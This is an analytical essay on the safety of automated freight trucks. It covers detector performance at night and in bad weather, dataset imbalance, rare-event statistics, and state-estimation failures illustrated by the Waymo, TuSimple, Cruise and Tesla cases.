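An experiment by Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, came close to reproducing the freight truck's situation. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a dataset filmed from moving vehicles, then tested them on images from a different dataset, ACDC: 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night.

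The main measure was mAP50, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. A detection counts as right if it names the correct class and its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The detectors' mAP50 was 50% to 63% lower at night than in clear daytime, 19% to 35% lower in rain, 16% to 24% lower in snow, and at most 3% lower in fog.

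For missed braking, the share of objects a detector fails to find is more informative. The table gives this share for Faster R-CNN, which kept the most of its daytime performance of the detectors tested.

| Objects missed | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 19% | 17% | 21% | 16% | 32% |
| People | 41% | 47% | 52% | 44% | 61% |
| Trucks | 44% | 33% | 40% | 52% | 59% |
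| Buses | 42% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 75% |

False detections also increased at night. Of the objects that Faster R-CNN labelled as cars, 48% were cars by day and only 18% at night. A truck relying on it would therefore fail to brake more often in the dark and, unless its software filtered out the false detections, would also brake unintentionally more often.

The daytime figures are less alarming than they look because they count each image separately and probably include many distant or half-hidden objects. A truck approaching a stopped car has many frames in which to detect it. The miss rates at night are about 1.4 to 1.8 times those by day, a smaller difference than the loss in mAP50 suggests. The ratio could be much higher for large nearby objects, which a detector rarely misses in daylight.

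Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to the change in conditions. That is slightly too strong, because the clear images come from one dataset and the dark ones from another, so the cameras, streets and labelling may differ too. The study also includes no test on clear daytime images from ACDC. However, performance barely fell on ACDC's foggy images, so the change of dataset alone is unlikely to explain a loss of more than half at night. Some of the samples are also small, with only 22 trucks and 57 buses in the night images.

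Performance also drops between conditions within a single dataset. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) compared the performance of YOLOv3, an older camera detector, on day and night scenes from three datasets. The detector's mAP fell at night from 68.9 to 36.5 on the first dataset, from 35.5 to 21.9 on the second and from 66.8 to 41.7 on the third, losses of 38% to 47%.

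Newer detectors do much better. Researchers often train detectors on clear daytime images and test them on a standard set of other conditions. Rain at night is the hardest of these, as *CD-FKD* (2026) also found. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports 10.1% mAP there for an earlier detector, while *GIFT* (2026) reached 49.9%. That is still well below daytime performance, as another version of GIFT scored 73.9% in sunshine. *VFM4SDG* (2026) found that most of the loss under such severe changes comes from missed objects, which for the freight truck means missed braking.

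### What truck datasets contain

Most public driving datasets come from cars. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that Princeton University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics recorded from a semi-truck in eight US states. It has 3,828 sequences, each lasting 15 to 25 seconds.

| Light | Sequences | Share | | Road | Sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
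| Day | 3,285 | 85.8% | | Highway | 3,244 | 84.7% |
| Night | 367 | 9.6% | | Outside towns | 351 | 9.2% |
| Dusk | 122 | 3.2% | | Urban | 233 | 6.1% |
| Dawn | 54 | 1.4% | | | | |

If the night sequences were split evenly among the three road types, only about 22 would show an urban road. The sand-hauling trucks in the Permian Basin spend at least 40% of their operating time between 6 pm and 6 am, roughly four times the share of night sequences in this dataset. Ghilotti and colleagues built the dataset for long-range highway driving, so the imbalance is not a flaw in their work. But a freight company that trained on it without checking for the imbalance would have a milder version of the freight truck's problem.

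Distance matters as much as light. Most driving datasets label objects only up to 70 to 100 m away, while the freight truck needs 99 m to stop and its driver needs 129 m. When Ghilotti and colleagues tested leading models on objects beyond 150 m, performance on tasks such as locating objects in three dimensions fell by 31% to 99%. A stopped car on a sunny highway can therefore be out of distribution because it is farther away than any car in the training data. An analyst who lists driving situations only by light and weather would overlook this.

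For *MAN TruckScenes* (Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues, 2024), the truck maker MAN and the Technical University of Munich picked 747 scenes of about 20 seconds from more than 25 hours of driving in Germany, deliberately including rain, fog, snow, darkness and freight terminals. They trained one detector for each type of sensor. The camera model performed poorly in difficult weather and light. The lidar model, which relies on distances measured with laser pulses, did worse in rain and fog, and the radar model was poor at detecting non-metal objects.

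On a scale from 0 to 1, the camera model scored 0.02 mAP, the radar model 0.07 and the lidar model 0.27. These are first attempts at detection up to 150 m, and the camera model used heavily reduced images, so the scores don't establish the limit of what each sensor can do. They still complicate the idea of adding a radar as a backup, which would help the freight truck with stopped cars in the dark but perhaps not with pedestrians.

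Because the scenes in MAN TruckScenes were chosen for their difficulty, the share with snow or darkness doesn't show how often a truck drives in either, and an analyst can't use it to justify an exposure rating. A random sample of driving would give a usable rating but would contain few of the rare cases that a model needs to learn. The freight company needs both kinds of data and has to keep them separate.

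*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps before training. Developers start with what the vehicle has to do, such as turning at junctions, reversing, or getting round a tight roundabout. They use these scenarios to derive the ODD that the dataset should cover, then compare it with what existing datasets contain. For the freight truck, this would quickly reveal the lack of night driving if one of the scenarios took place at night.

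### Rare in training or absent from it

Mahin and colleagues removed night scenes from the training data, so night was out-of-distribution for the detectors they tested. In *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used driving dataset, night scenes were rare but made up the same proportion of the training and test data. Two camera-based detectors still lost 55% and 58% of their performance at night, about as much as the detectors that had never been trained on night scenes. Including some night driving in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good performance at night.

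Part of the loss probably comes from something other than darkness. The nuScenes paper notes that its night scenes contain very few objects and that people find it harder to label what they can barely see, and either could have lowered the scores. A lidar detector also lost 36% at night on nuScenes, although lidar supplies its own light. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, by contrast, a lidar detector improved by about 3% at night.

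The difference between "rare" and "absent" appears clearly in the average error that training minimises. If r is the share of training examples recorded at night, that average is:

L = (1 − r) · L(day) + r · L(night)

When r is 5%, an improvement at night reduces the average one nineteenth as much as the same improvement by day. When r is zero, the average does not include night performance.

Object classes can be unbalanced too. The BDD100K images that Mahin and colleagues used for training contain 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses, a ratio of 51 to 1. At night, all five detectors lost roughly 77% or more of their average precision for buses, compared with 22% to 34% for cars. The lack of examples may have contributed, but the test included only 57 buses, too few to separate this from other causes, such as the shape of a bus or the position of its lights.

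### What average accuracy hides

Suppose the freight truck's model misses 1% of the obstacles that matter by day and 20% at night. These figures are illustrative, and the ratio is much larger than the one Mahin and colleagues measured. If 5% of the obstacles in the test set appear at night, the overall miss rate is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

A supplier could truthfully report that the model detects 98% of obstacles. But if the truck meets 40% of its obstacles at night, it misses:

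0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%

Both calculations use the same model and differ only in the mix of conditions. On the road, 93% of the model's misses would occur at night.

The average miss rate on the test set can also improve while the truck gets more dangerous. Suppose retraining lowers the model's miss rate to 0.5% by day but raises it to 25% at night. The average then falls from 1.95% to 1.73% on the test set but rises from 8.6% to 10.3% on the road. A team that selects new versions by their overall score would release the retrained model.

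Reporting the two rates separately avoids the problem, and takes no extra work if the images are already labelled day or night. The developers can then weight the rates by the mix of day and night driving the haulage company expects. But this only works for conditions that somebody thought to label. If the truck performs poorly on wet asphalt under street lamps, the night rate will hide that, just as the overall rate hid the poor performance at night.

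### How many night encounters are enough

Separate figures need enough data behind them. If a model has a probability p of missing an obstacle at night, the chance that it detects n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. For small p, the solution is close to:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the following numbers for the freight truck:

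| Miss rate at night to rule out | Night encounters needed without a miss | Size of a test set with 5% night |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 600,000 |

If the sample contains one miss, the company needs about 474 encounters instead of 300 to show a miss rate below 1%.

The night images that Mahin and colleagues used contain only 22 trucks, too few to measure a detector's miss rate precisely. Even if a detector had found all 22, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 13%. The five detectors missed between 13 and 17 of them, which is enough to show that all five perform badly on trucks at night.

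The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent. Two hundred consecutive frames of the same parked car count as little more than one encounter, because the light, the background and the car hardly change. By that standard, TruckDrive's 367 night sequences could support a bound of about 0.8% at best, and only if each one contained a different relevant obstacle and the model missed none.

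If a truck meets a stationary vehicle on an unlit road once every 100 hours of night driving, collecting 300 encounters takes 30,000 night hours. One truck driven 3,000 hours a year, 40% of them at night, would need 25 years. Fifty trucks would need six months, which is feasible for a large haulier. Staging the encounters on a test track is quicker, but the company then has to argue that the track resembles the roads.

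### Pedestrians in the dark

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians depends on detecting them early. On an urban street at 14 m/s, the freight truck needs 26.6 m to stop, with the same delay and braking rate as before. If the model first detects a pedestrian in the dark at 15 m, the truck is still travelling at nearly 11 m/s (39 km/h) when it reaches that person.

Real images of pedestrians at night are scarce and expensive to label. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an image generator to redraw labelled daytime street images as night scenes, keeping the original boxes around the pedestrians. The generator could smear or erase a small, distant figure while the label remains, which would train the pedestrian detector to find people in empty patches of road. To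 prevent this, the method penalises the generator whenever a separate detector can no longer find the pedestrians at their labelled positions.

Two detectors were tested on the EuroCity Persons dataset. The results are log-average miss rates, which average the share of pedestrians missed across several limits on false alarms.

| Night-time training images | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the synthetic images | 20% | 19% |
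| Synthetic images only | 16% | 18% |
| Synthetic images and some real ones | 14% | 17% |
| Full set of real images | 14% | 16% |

Synthetic images alone gave Pedestron two thirds of the benefit of the full real set, but gave YOLO only one third. Adding one real image for every five synthetic ones gave Pedestron the rest of the benefit. This is encouraging for a haulage company with little night footage.

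In the bottom row, with all the available real night images in the training set, the detectors still missed 14% and 16% of pedestrians. Some of those people were probably far away or partly hidden, and a detector might have missed them by day as well. A lack of night images in the training set can't account for all of these misses. The results are for single images, with no vehicle braking, so they don't show how many pedestrians a vehicle with emergency braking would hit.

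### Rebalancing and larger models

The easiest remedy for unbalanced data is to give rare examples more weight. If night images make up 5% of the data, developers can raise their share of the weight in the average error to 40% by multiplying the weight of each one by about 12.7. Training then puts more emphasis on reducing errors at night, which may lower daytime accuracy. Rebalancing adds no information, though. If the night images show only a few dozen roads, the model may learn those particular roads instead of learning about darkness. Rebalancing also does nothing for a condition that is absent from the data, because there are no examples to weight.

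In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, a larger model performed better both by day and at night, but lost almost as large a share of its performance in the dark. The medium-sized YOLOv8m scored 0.67 mAP50 by day and 0.32 at night, a loss of 53%, while the small YOLOv8n scored 0.60 and 0.26, a loss of 58%. YOLO11m, a newer model similar in size to YOLOv8m, did no better than it at night.

Broad pretraining seems to help more than size. *VFM4SDG* uses vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge and varied image collections. Using them improved two modern detectors by 11.1% and 10.7% in rain at night, the largest gains in any condition tested. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* also builds on such a network and reports its largest gain, 40.4% over an earlier method, for trucks in rain at night.

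The general image collections used to train these networks very likely include plenty of night scenes, even if the driving images added later are all from daytime. Night is then not truly absent from the training data, which may be why the networks work so well. This also makes the safety analysis harder to document, because a truck maker can ask a supplier how many night images its driving dataset contains but will have trouble getting that number for a general collection of many millions of pictures.

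### Robotaxis on flooded roads

Developers can easily foresee flooded roads, but vehicles rarely encounter them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. NHTSA warned in its recall letter that entering a flooded road can cause a loss of control and increase the risk of a crash or injury.

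The software had detected the water but responded wrongly, so more training images of floods might not have prevented this incident. The case is more like the hidden pedestrian between parked cars, where the specification had a gap, than like a detector that fails in the dark.

While working on a permanent remedy, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions to keep vehicles away from faster roads that might flood. In the notation used for night driving, this reduces q, the share of time spent in the dangerous situation, but does not change P(F | flood). The approach depends on knowing in advance where roads will flood. A month after the incident, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the authorities had issued a flash flood advisory, and several Waymo vehicles got stuck. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that one of them, carrying a member of the newspaper's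 staff, got stuck three times in a single journey. She said it once drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it may not have detected the water.

Waymo paused its service in five southern cities that month. It resumed service in San Antonio in September, after updates that included the ability to detect floodwater, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one robotaxi blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled in a flooded street. Waymo suspended the service that day. The following week, it suspended service before the storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

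An exposure rating describes such events poorly because it does not reflect how many vehicles encounter them at once. If a city floods on two days a year, flooding takes up about half a percent of operating time, which is rated E2. A situation that took up the same share of time but affected each vehicle on a different day would get the same rating. A flood affects the whole fleet within hours, and every vehicle has the same software and the same weakness, at a time when ambulances need the roads. ISO 26262 rates the risk of one vehicle and has no method for adding up the risk across a fleet.

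Operators tend to extend their service one condition at a time. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing in snow and winter conditions in late November. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *The Biggest Gap in Driverless Trucking Isn’t Tech. It’s Safety Validation* (2026), Stefan Heck, the head of the fleet technology company Nauto, expects the first driverless trucks to stay on routes such as Interstate 10 across the southern United States, where weather and traffic are more predictable. Choosing a dry route also reduces q without improving the model, but it helps much more with rain than with darkness, because a truck that has to run 20 hours a day to pay for itself has to drive at night.

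### Whether more data makes rare conditions ordinary

Many developers would reply that night and rain are out-of-distribution only until the company has recorded enough driving in them, after which the hazard is reduced to an ordinary matter of accuracy. This is largely true of night driving. Night comes every day, fifty trucks can collect a useful number of encounters in half a year, and the pedestrian results show that training on real night images reduces the miss rate.

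Data on rare events takes much longer to collect. Suppose a truck meets a certain obstacle, such as a trailer that has broken loose, once in 10 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would meet it 15 times a year and need 20 years to collect 300 encounters. Heck thinks developers need hundreds of billions of miles, and he points out that simulation covers only situations somebody has already thought of. His company has a commercial interest in fleet data, but the arithmetic supports his view of the problem's scale. The same 1,000 trucks would take more than 600 years to drive 100 billion miles.

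One kind of event that rare might not matter much, but there are many kinds. If 300 kinds each occur once in 10 million miles, a truck encounters one of them about every 33,000 miles, or four to five times a year. An analyst who considered each kind separately would probably give it the lowest exposure rating, even though the truck encounters such events regularly.

Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, looks for such events directly instead of waiting for a fleet to encounter them. He observes that public driving datasets overwhelmingly show uneventful driving, whereas people with dashcams like to share recordings of unusual events. His method combines guide words such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding" with a detailed list of things on and around roads, then searches for recordings of each plausible combination. It uses guide words as a HAZOP does, but applies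 them to the vehicle's surroundings rather than its functions. The resulting catalogue illustrates more than 300 hazardous conditions, including open and exploding manholes, with over 1,000 recordings. Most of these conditions are triggering conditions in the terminology of ISO 21448.

The catalogue would give the freight company a far better list of situations than one based on speed, road type and pedestrians. But it averages only three or four recordings per condition, which is enough to design a test but far fewer than the 300 encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1%. And because people upload what is striking, the recordings can't be used to estimate how often a situation occurs, which an exposure rating requires.

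Scenario frequencies have to come from ordinary vehicles. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a method to record how often each driving scenario occurs in customers' cars and which of its features tend to occur together. This would supply the dependence between triggering conditions and scenarios that ISO 21448 calls for. They have not yet settled how best to represent those connections.

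Developers may not need examples of every rare event if their models generalise well. A human driver brakes for a mattress on the road without having practised on mattresses, and results from broadly pretrained networks suggest that models are getting better at this. Czarnecki also accepts that no list will ever be complete, and proposes that developers build systems to handle representative cases from broad categories. The freight company could test this by withholding whole categories from training and measuring how the truck responds to them. Good results would be evidence that the truck can handle the withheld categories, and weaker evidence that it can handle categories nobody has listed.

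## When the system misjudges the state it is operating in

A freight truck can hit a stopped car that its camera model correctly detected in good time if the software overestimates how hard the truck can brake. Suppose the model detects the car at 150 m, and the software waits to brake until the car is 99 m away, the distance the truck needs to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². If a heavy load and a wet road limit the truck to 3.5 m/s², it hits the car at about 16 m/s (57 km/h).

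The system's estimate of its operational state determines which rules apply, such as whether it may drive at all, how early it brakes and what it does after a collision. A detector that misses an object may find it in the next frame, a tenth of a second later, but the state estimate can stay wrong for minutes while every component that relies on it works as designed. Training on more pictures of stopped cars won't correct this error.

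Some of these errors concern the vehicle's location and the conditions around it, above all whether it is inside its ODD. Others concern the vehicle itself: its load, its current manoeuvre, or whether it has just hit something. The rest concern who is driving.

### True state and estimated state

Suppose the haulage company keeps the original limits of daytime highway driving and has the system switch itself off everywhere else. The truck can be inside or outside those limits, and the system can estimate that it is inside or outside them, which gives four possible combinations.

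| True state | Estimate: inside the ODD | Estimate: outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Highway by day (inside) | The system drives, and the HARA rates what can go wrong | The system switches off needlessly, which the HARA covers if it lists cutting out without warning |
| Urban street, or highway at night (outside) | The system drives where nobody designed it to, and the HARA leaves this out | The driver drives, so the system creates no hazard |

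The lower left cell is missing from the HARA because the analysts dropped the night and urban events. Mismatches about the vehicle and the driver are less uniform:

| True state | Estimated state | What the truck does | Covered by the truck's HARA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trailer | Empty trailer | Brakes too late | Yes, as missed braking |
| Driving straight ahead | Partway through a left turn | Steers across the next lane | Yes, as lane departure |
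| A person is under the truck | Nothing is under the truck | Moves off | No |
| The driver expects the system to steer | The driver has taken over | Drifts out of its lane | Partly: the rating assumes a driver who is ready to steer |

Analysts can't rate every possible mismatch. With 48 driving situations, as in the lane-centring study, there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways to mistake one for another, most of them harmless or implausible. Analysts can build a shorter list from the ODD. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the ODD as a safety envelope and suggests using it to work out how a system could leave that envelope. For the freight truck, the analysts could take each ODD limit and add one situation just beyond it with the system still on. That would put the night and urban events back into the HARA.

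### Hands-off driving on the wrong road

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed such an error for a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, a car is on a motorway-like road close to a real motorway. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the car offers the hands-off function, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object.

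Their HARA does list unintended activation, rated S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. Their SOTIF analysis of the same error also gives S2 and C2. Since neither rating is zero, ISO 21448 requires them to assess the remaining risk. They assume for the example that this risk is too high, and require the system to use diverse sensing to keep the car within its ODD.

The QM rating agrees with the ASIL table, but only because a hazard rated S2 and C2 is QM at E2 or below. Abbaspour and colleagues instead justify the rating by arguing that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. This counts the driver twice, because the controllability rating already includes what drivers can do. Their argument is also weak here because they acknowledge that drivers may not know which conditions the function requires.

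For someone who drives an hour a day, the 1% limit of E2 is 36 seconds, or 800 m at 80 km/h, so a commute with a longer stretch of such road would already be E3. The severity rating is also questionable, because the diagram of causes refers to a collision with oncoming traffic, which could easily be fatal at motorway speeds.

| Ratings | Possible reason for the change | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| S2, E2, C2 | As published | QM |
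| S2, E3, C2 | The road takes up 1% to 10% of driving time | A |
| S2, E4, C2 | The driver uses the road on almost every trip | B |
| S2, E2, C3 | More than one driver in ten reacts too late | A |
| S3, E2, C2 | The car hits an oncoming vehicle at speed | A |
| S3, E3, C3 | All three ratings rise by one class | C |

Raising any one rating by one class would give the event an ASIL. The example supports Abbaspour and colleagues' warning about QM ratings, but it doesn't show that a HARA cannot handle a misjudged ODD. Their HARA identified the error, and higher ratings would have led to a safety goal with an ASIL.

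### An outdated steering command

On 6 April 2022, a truck with a driving system made by TuSimple was travelling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, when it veered left, crossed another lane and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were on board, and nobody was hurt. According to an internal company report described in the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had switched on the driving system without properly rebooting it, and the system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) states that the command was left over from an earlier disengagement.

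At 65 mph, a truck covers about 4.4 km in two and a half minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that a truck should not respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. At the same speed, a truck travels about 60 cm in that time.

TuSimple reported to NHTSA that the truck was inside its ODD, as quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). A monitor that checked only the road and the weather would therefore have let the system switch on. The errors concerned the manoeuvre and the system's readiness, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a trained model caused them.

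TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. The Carnegie Mellon researchers disagreed, arguing that the system should have refused to engage when it wasn't working properly and should never have allowed such a sharp turn at that speed. TuSimple later changed the system so that nobody can engage it unless it is fully functional, which supports their view. TuSimple (2023) reported that FMCSA had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one.

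The freight truck's HARA covers this behaviour as lane departure, rated C2 because an alert driver can usually steer back. In Tucson, the safety driver tried to countersteer, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. The truck still crossed a lane and reached the barrier, though TuSimple reported only a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit. One crash can't establish what share of drivers would do better, but it suggests rating a sudden sharp turn, which would be ASIL D at C3, separately from a slow drift.

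### A frontal collision classified as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then moved off, dragging her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the causes, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with the California regulator. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the robotaxi's lidar sensors. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the collision software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. As a result, the software instructed the car to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place.

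The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the error about the collision.

The software had also stopped tracking the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Exponent found that this did not contribute to the car's response after the collision, because the software treats anything it hits that isn't a vehicle as a person. A better pedestrian classifier would therefore not have been enough to keep the car still, since the software needed her location.

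Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. In Koopman's view, the car should have needed their permission to move again, since its recent data indicated that it had probably struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Waiting a few seconds would have given them a chance to intervene. The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body caused a difference in its wheel speeds, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Without that, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

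Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and estimates that the software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash came after Cruise's fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. If the rate is one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one event in 5 million miles is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. At one per 100 million miles, it is about 5%. A single event can't rule out either rate, but it is more likely under the higher one.

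An analyst who had thought of this situation would have rated it E1. With S3 and C3, that gives only ASIL A, although a fleet of 1,000 freight trucks could have up to 15 such events a year.

### Impaired cameras without a timely warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. It includes software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating that software on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no alert until just before impact.

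In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare can thus hide the car in front from the system without the system recognizing the glare as a problem. A warning that arrives with the collision is too late to help the driver. The freight truck's driver, for example, would need it about 4.4 seconds earlier.

According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, which the agency thinks may have led to under-reporting. Nine is therefore a minimum count and can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

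On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the earlier stage (NHTSA, 2026). It was still open on 2 July, when the agency sent Tesla more questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long FSD takes to recognise each kind of obstruction, how much later it alerts the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help the agency estimate a crash rate.

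The letter also describes an error about who is driving. The circumstances of the crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that the system had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA doesn't count ordinary rain and darkness as reduced visibility if wipers and headlights can deal with them, so the investigation has little bearing on the freight truck's problem with unlit roads.

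### Malfunction or functional insufficiency

Under ISO 26262, an error about the operational state belongs in the HARA only if it counts as a malfunction. The cases differ in how well they fit:

| Error | Reason to call it a malfunction | Reason to call it an insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple: an old command treated as current | The software should have erased the command | None apparent |
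| Cruise: a frontal impact classified as a side impact | A software update corrected it | The software worked as designed, but with too little lidar data |
| Cruise: a mislabelled lane edge | The map contained wrong data | The design relied too heavily on a perfect map |
| Tesla: impaired cameras treated as sound | Warning the driver is one of the system's functions | Cameras have limits in glare and dust |

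Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the Cruise crash. Koopman concludes that safety work has to cover functional insufficiencies as well as implementation defects. Cruise called the problem a defect in its recall report, but that is a term in US recall law and doesn't determine how the problem is classified under ISO standards.

ISO 26262's definition of a systematic failure is open to interpretation. Khlaaf quotes the standard as saying that the cause of such a failure "can only be eliminated by a change of the design", documentation or other relevant factors. Cruise's error fits, because the company removed it by changing the software. But retraining a model is also a change of design, so on this reading nearly every error of a trained model would be a systematic failure, and little would remain for ISO 21448 to cover.

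Comparing the behaviour with the specification gives a narrower test. If Cruise's specification required the collision software to locate a person lying in front of the car, the software malfunctioned, but if the specification never mentioned such a person, it was insufficient. But companies write their own specifications, so a vague one would exclude errors from the HARA.

Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by making the state estimate part of the item. The lane-centring study did so by listing switching off under inadequate perception as a function. If "switch off outside the ODD" is a function of the freight truck, analysts can apply the guide word "loss of function" to it and identify the case where the truck keeps driving itself at night, whatever the reason. The same approach works for "stay still after a collision". The analysts still have to add driving situations outside the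 ODD to their list.

### What an ODD monitor has to achieve

A geofence compares the vehicle's position with a map and allows the system to drive only within marked areas. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a geofencing monitor that combines satellite positioning, cameras and radar, and they set numerical requirements for it as a proof of concept. At least five times a second, the monitor would calculate a confidence score for whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). A score below 0.80 would trigger an alert and a controlled slowdown. The monitor would have to be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

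A monitor could meet both limits with a single six-minute error in ten hours, which is 1% of the time. A car at 100 km/h covers 10 km in six minutes. The average also hides errors on the roads that matter. If motorway-like side roads make up less than 1% of driving, as the E2 rating implies, a monitor could be wrong on every one of them and still be right 99% of the time. A separate requirement for those roads would prevent this.

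Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible risk target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so to meet the target, at most one false classification in 1,000 can lead to an undesired event. If one driver in ten fails to prevent the harm, which is the limit of controllability class C2, at most one false classification in 100 can create a dangerous situation.

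Satellite positioning can't always distinguish two parallel roads. The proposed requirements allow an error of up to 10 m before the system must recalibrate or switch to other sensors, and a side road may be closer to the motorway than that. Cameras can look for traffic lights, junctions and pedestrians, but the freight truck's camera model is least reliable in exactly the places it would have to recognise. Other states are easier to check without it:

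| State to check | Source independent of the camera model | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Highway or urban road | Satellite positioning and a map | Parallel roads, and errors in the map |
| Day or night | Clock, date and position | Whether the road has street lighting |
| Low sun ahead | Clock, position and heading | Reflections, dust and fog |
| Load | Sensors on the axles | Grip on a wet road |
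| Collision | Accelerometers | Whether someone is under the truck |

As with redundant pedestrian recognisers, several sources help less if they share a weakness. If positioning and radar are both compared with the same map, an error in the map can cause both to give the wrong result, and a third sensor using that map would hardly help.

Requiring all sources to agree also makes needless shutdowns more common. If each of three sources wrongly reports that the truck is outside its ODD 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one does so about 3% of the time. The freight company would have to decide how often it can ask a driver to take over at highway speed.

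The safe response also depends on the vehicle's state. Abbaspour and colleagues would have the car slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts more than 3 m from the map boundary within 30 seconds. On a fast road, that could cause the rear-end collision that the HARA for unintended braking is meant to prevent. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre had the opposite problem, because the car moved to clear the lane when it should have stayed still. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design. A driverless freight truck that stops in its lane after every uncertain impact would avoid dragging anyone, but on an unlit highway it would become a stationary obstacle that the next truck has to detect.

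## Whether a system can tell when it is wrong

The freight truck's developers could program it to brake or hand over to the driver whenever the camera model's confidence drops below a threshold. They could also add a detector that flags images that look unlike the training data. Either signal would help on an unlit road only if it stayed reliable in conditions where the model is unreliable.

Neither would lower the ASIL for missed braking, because both are inside the item. The developers would have to show that whichever one they rely on works.

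### How a model produces a confidence score

For each class, the last layer of a classifier produces a number, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to zₙ into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

If the logits for part of an image are 4 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background", the confidence in "car" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 94%. An object detector scores many candidate boxes in each image and discards those that score below a threshold. Some detectors score each class separately, so their scores needn't add up to 1.

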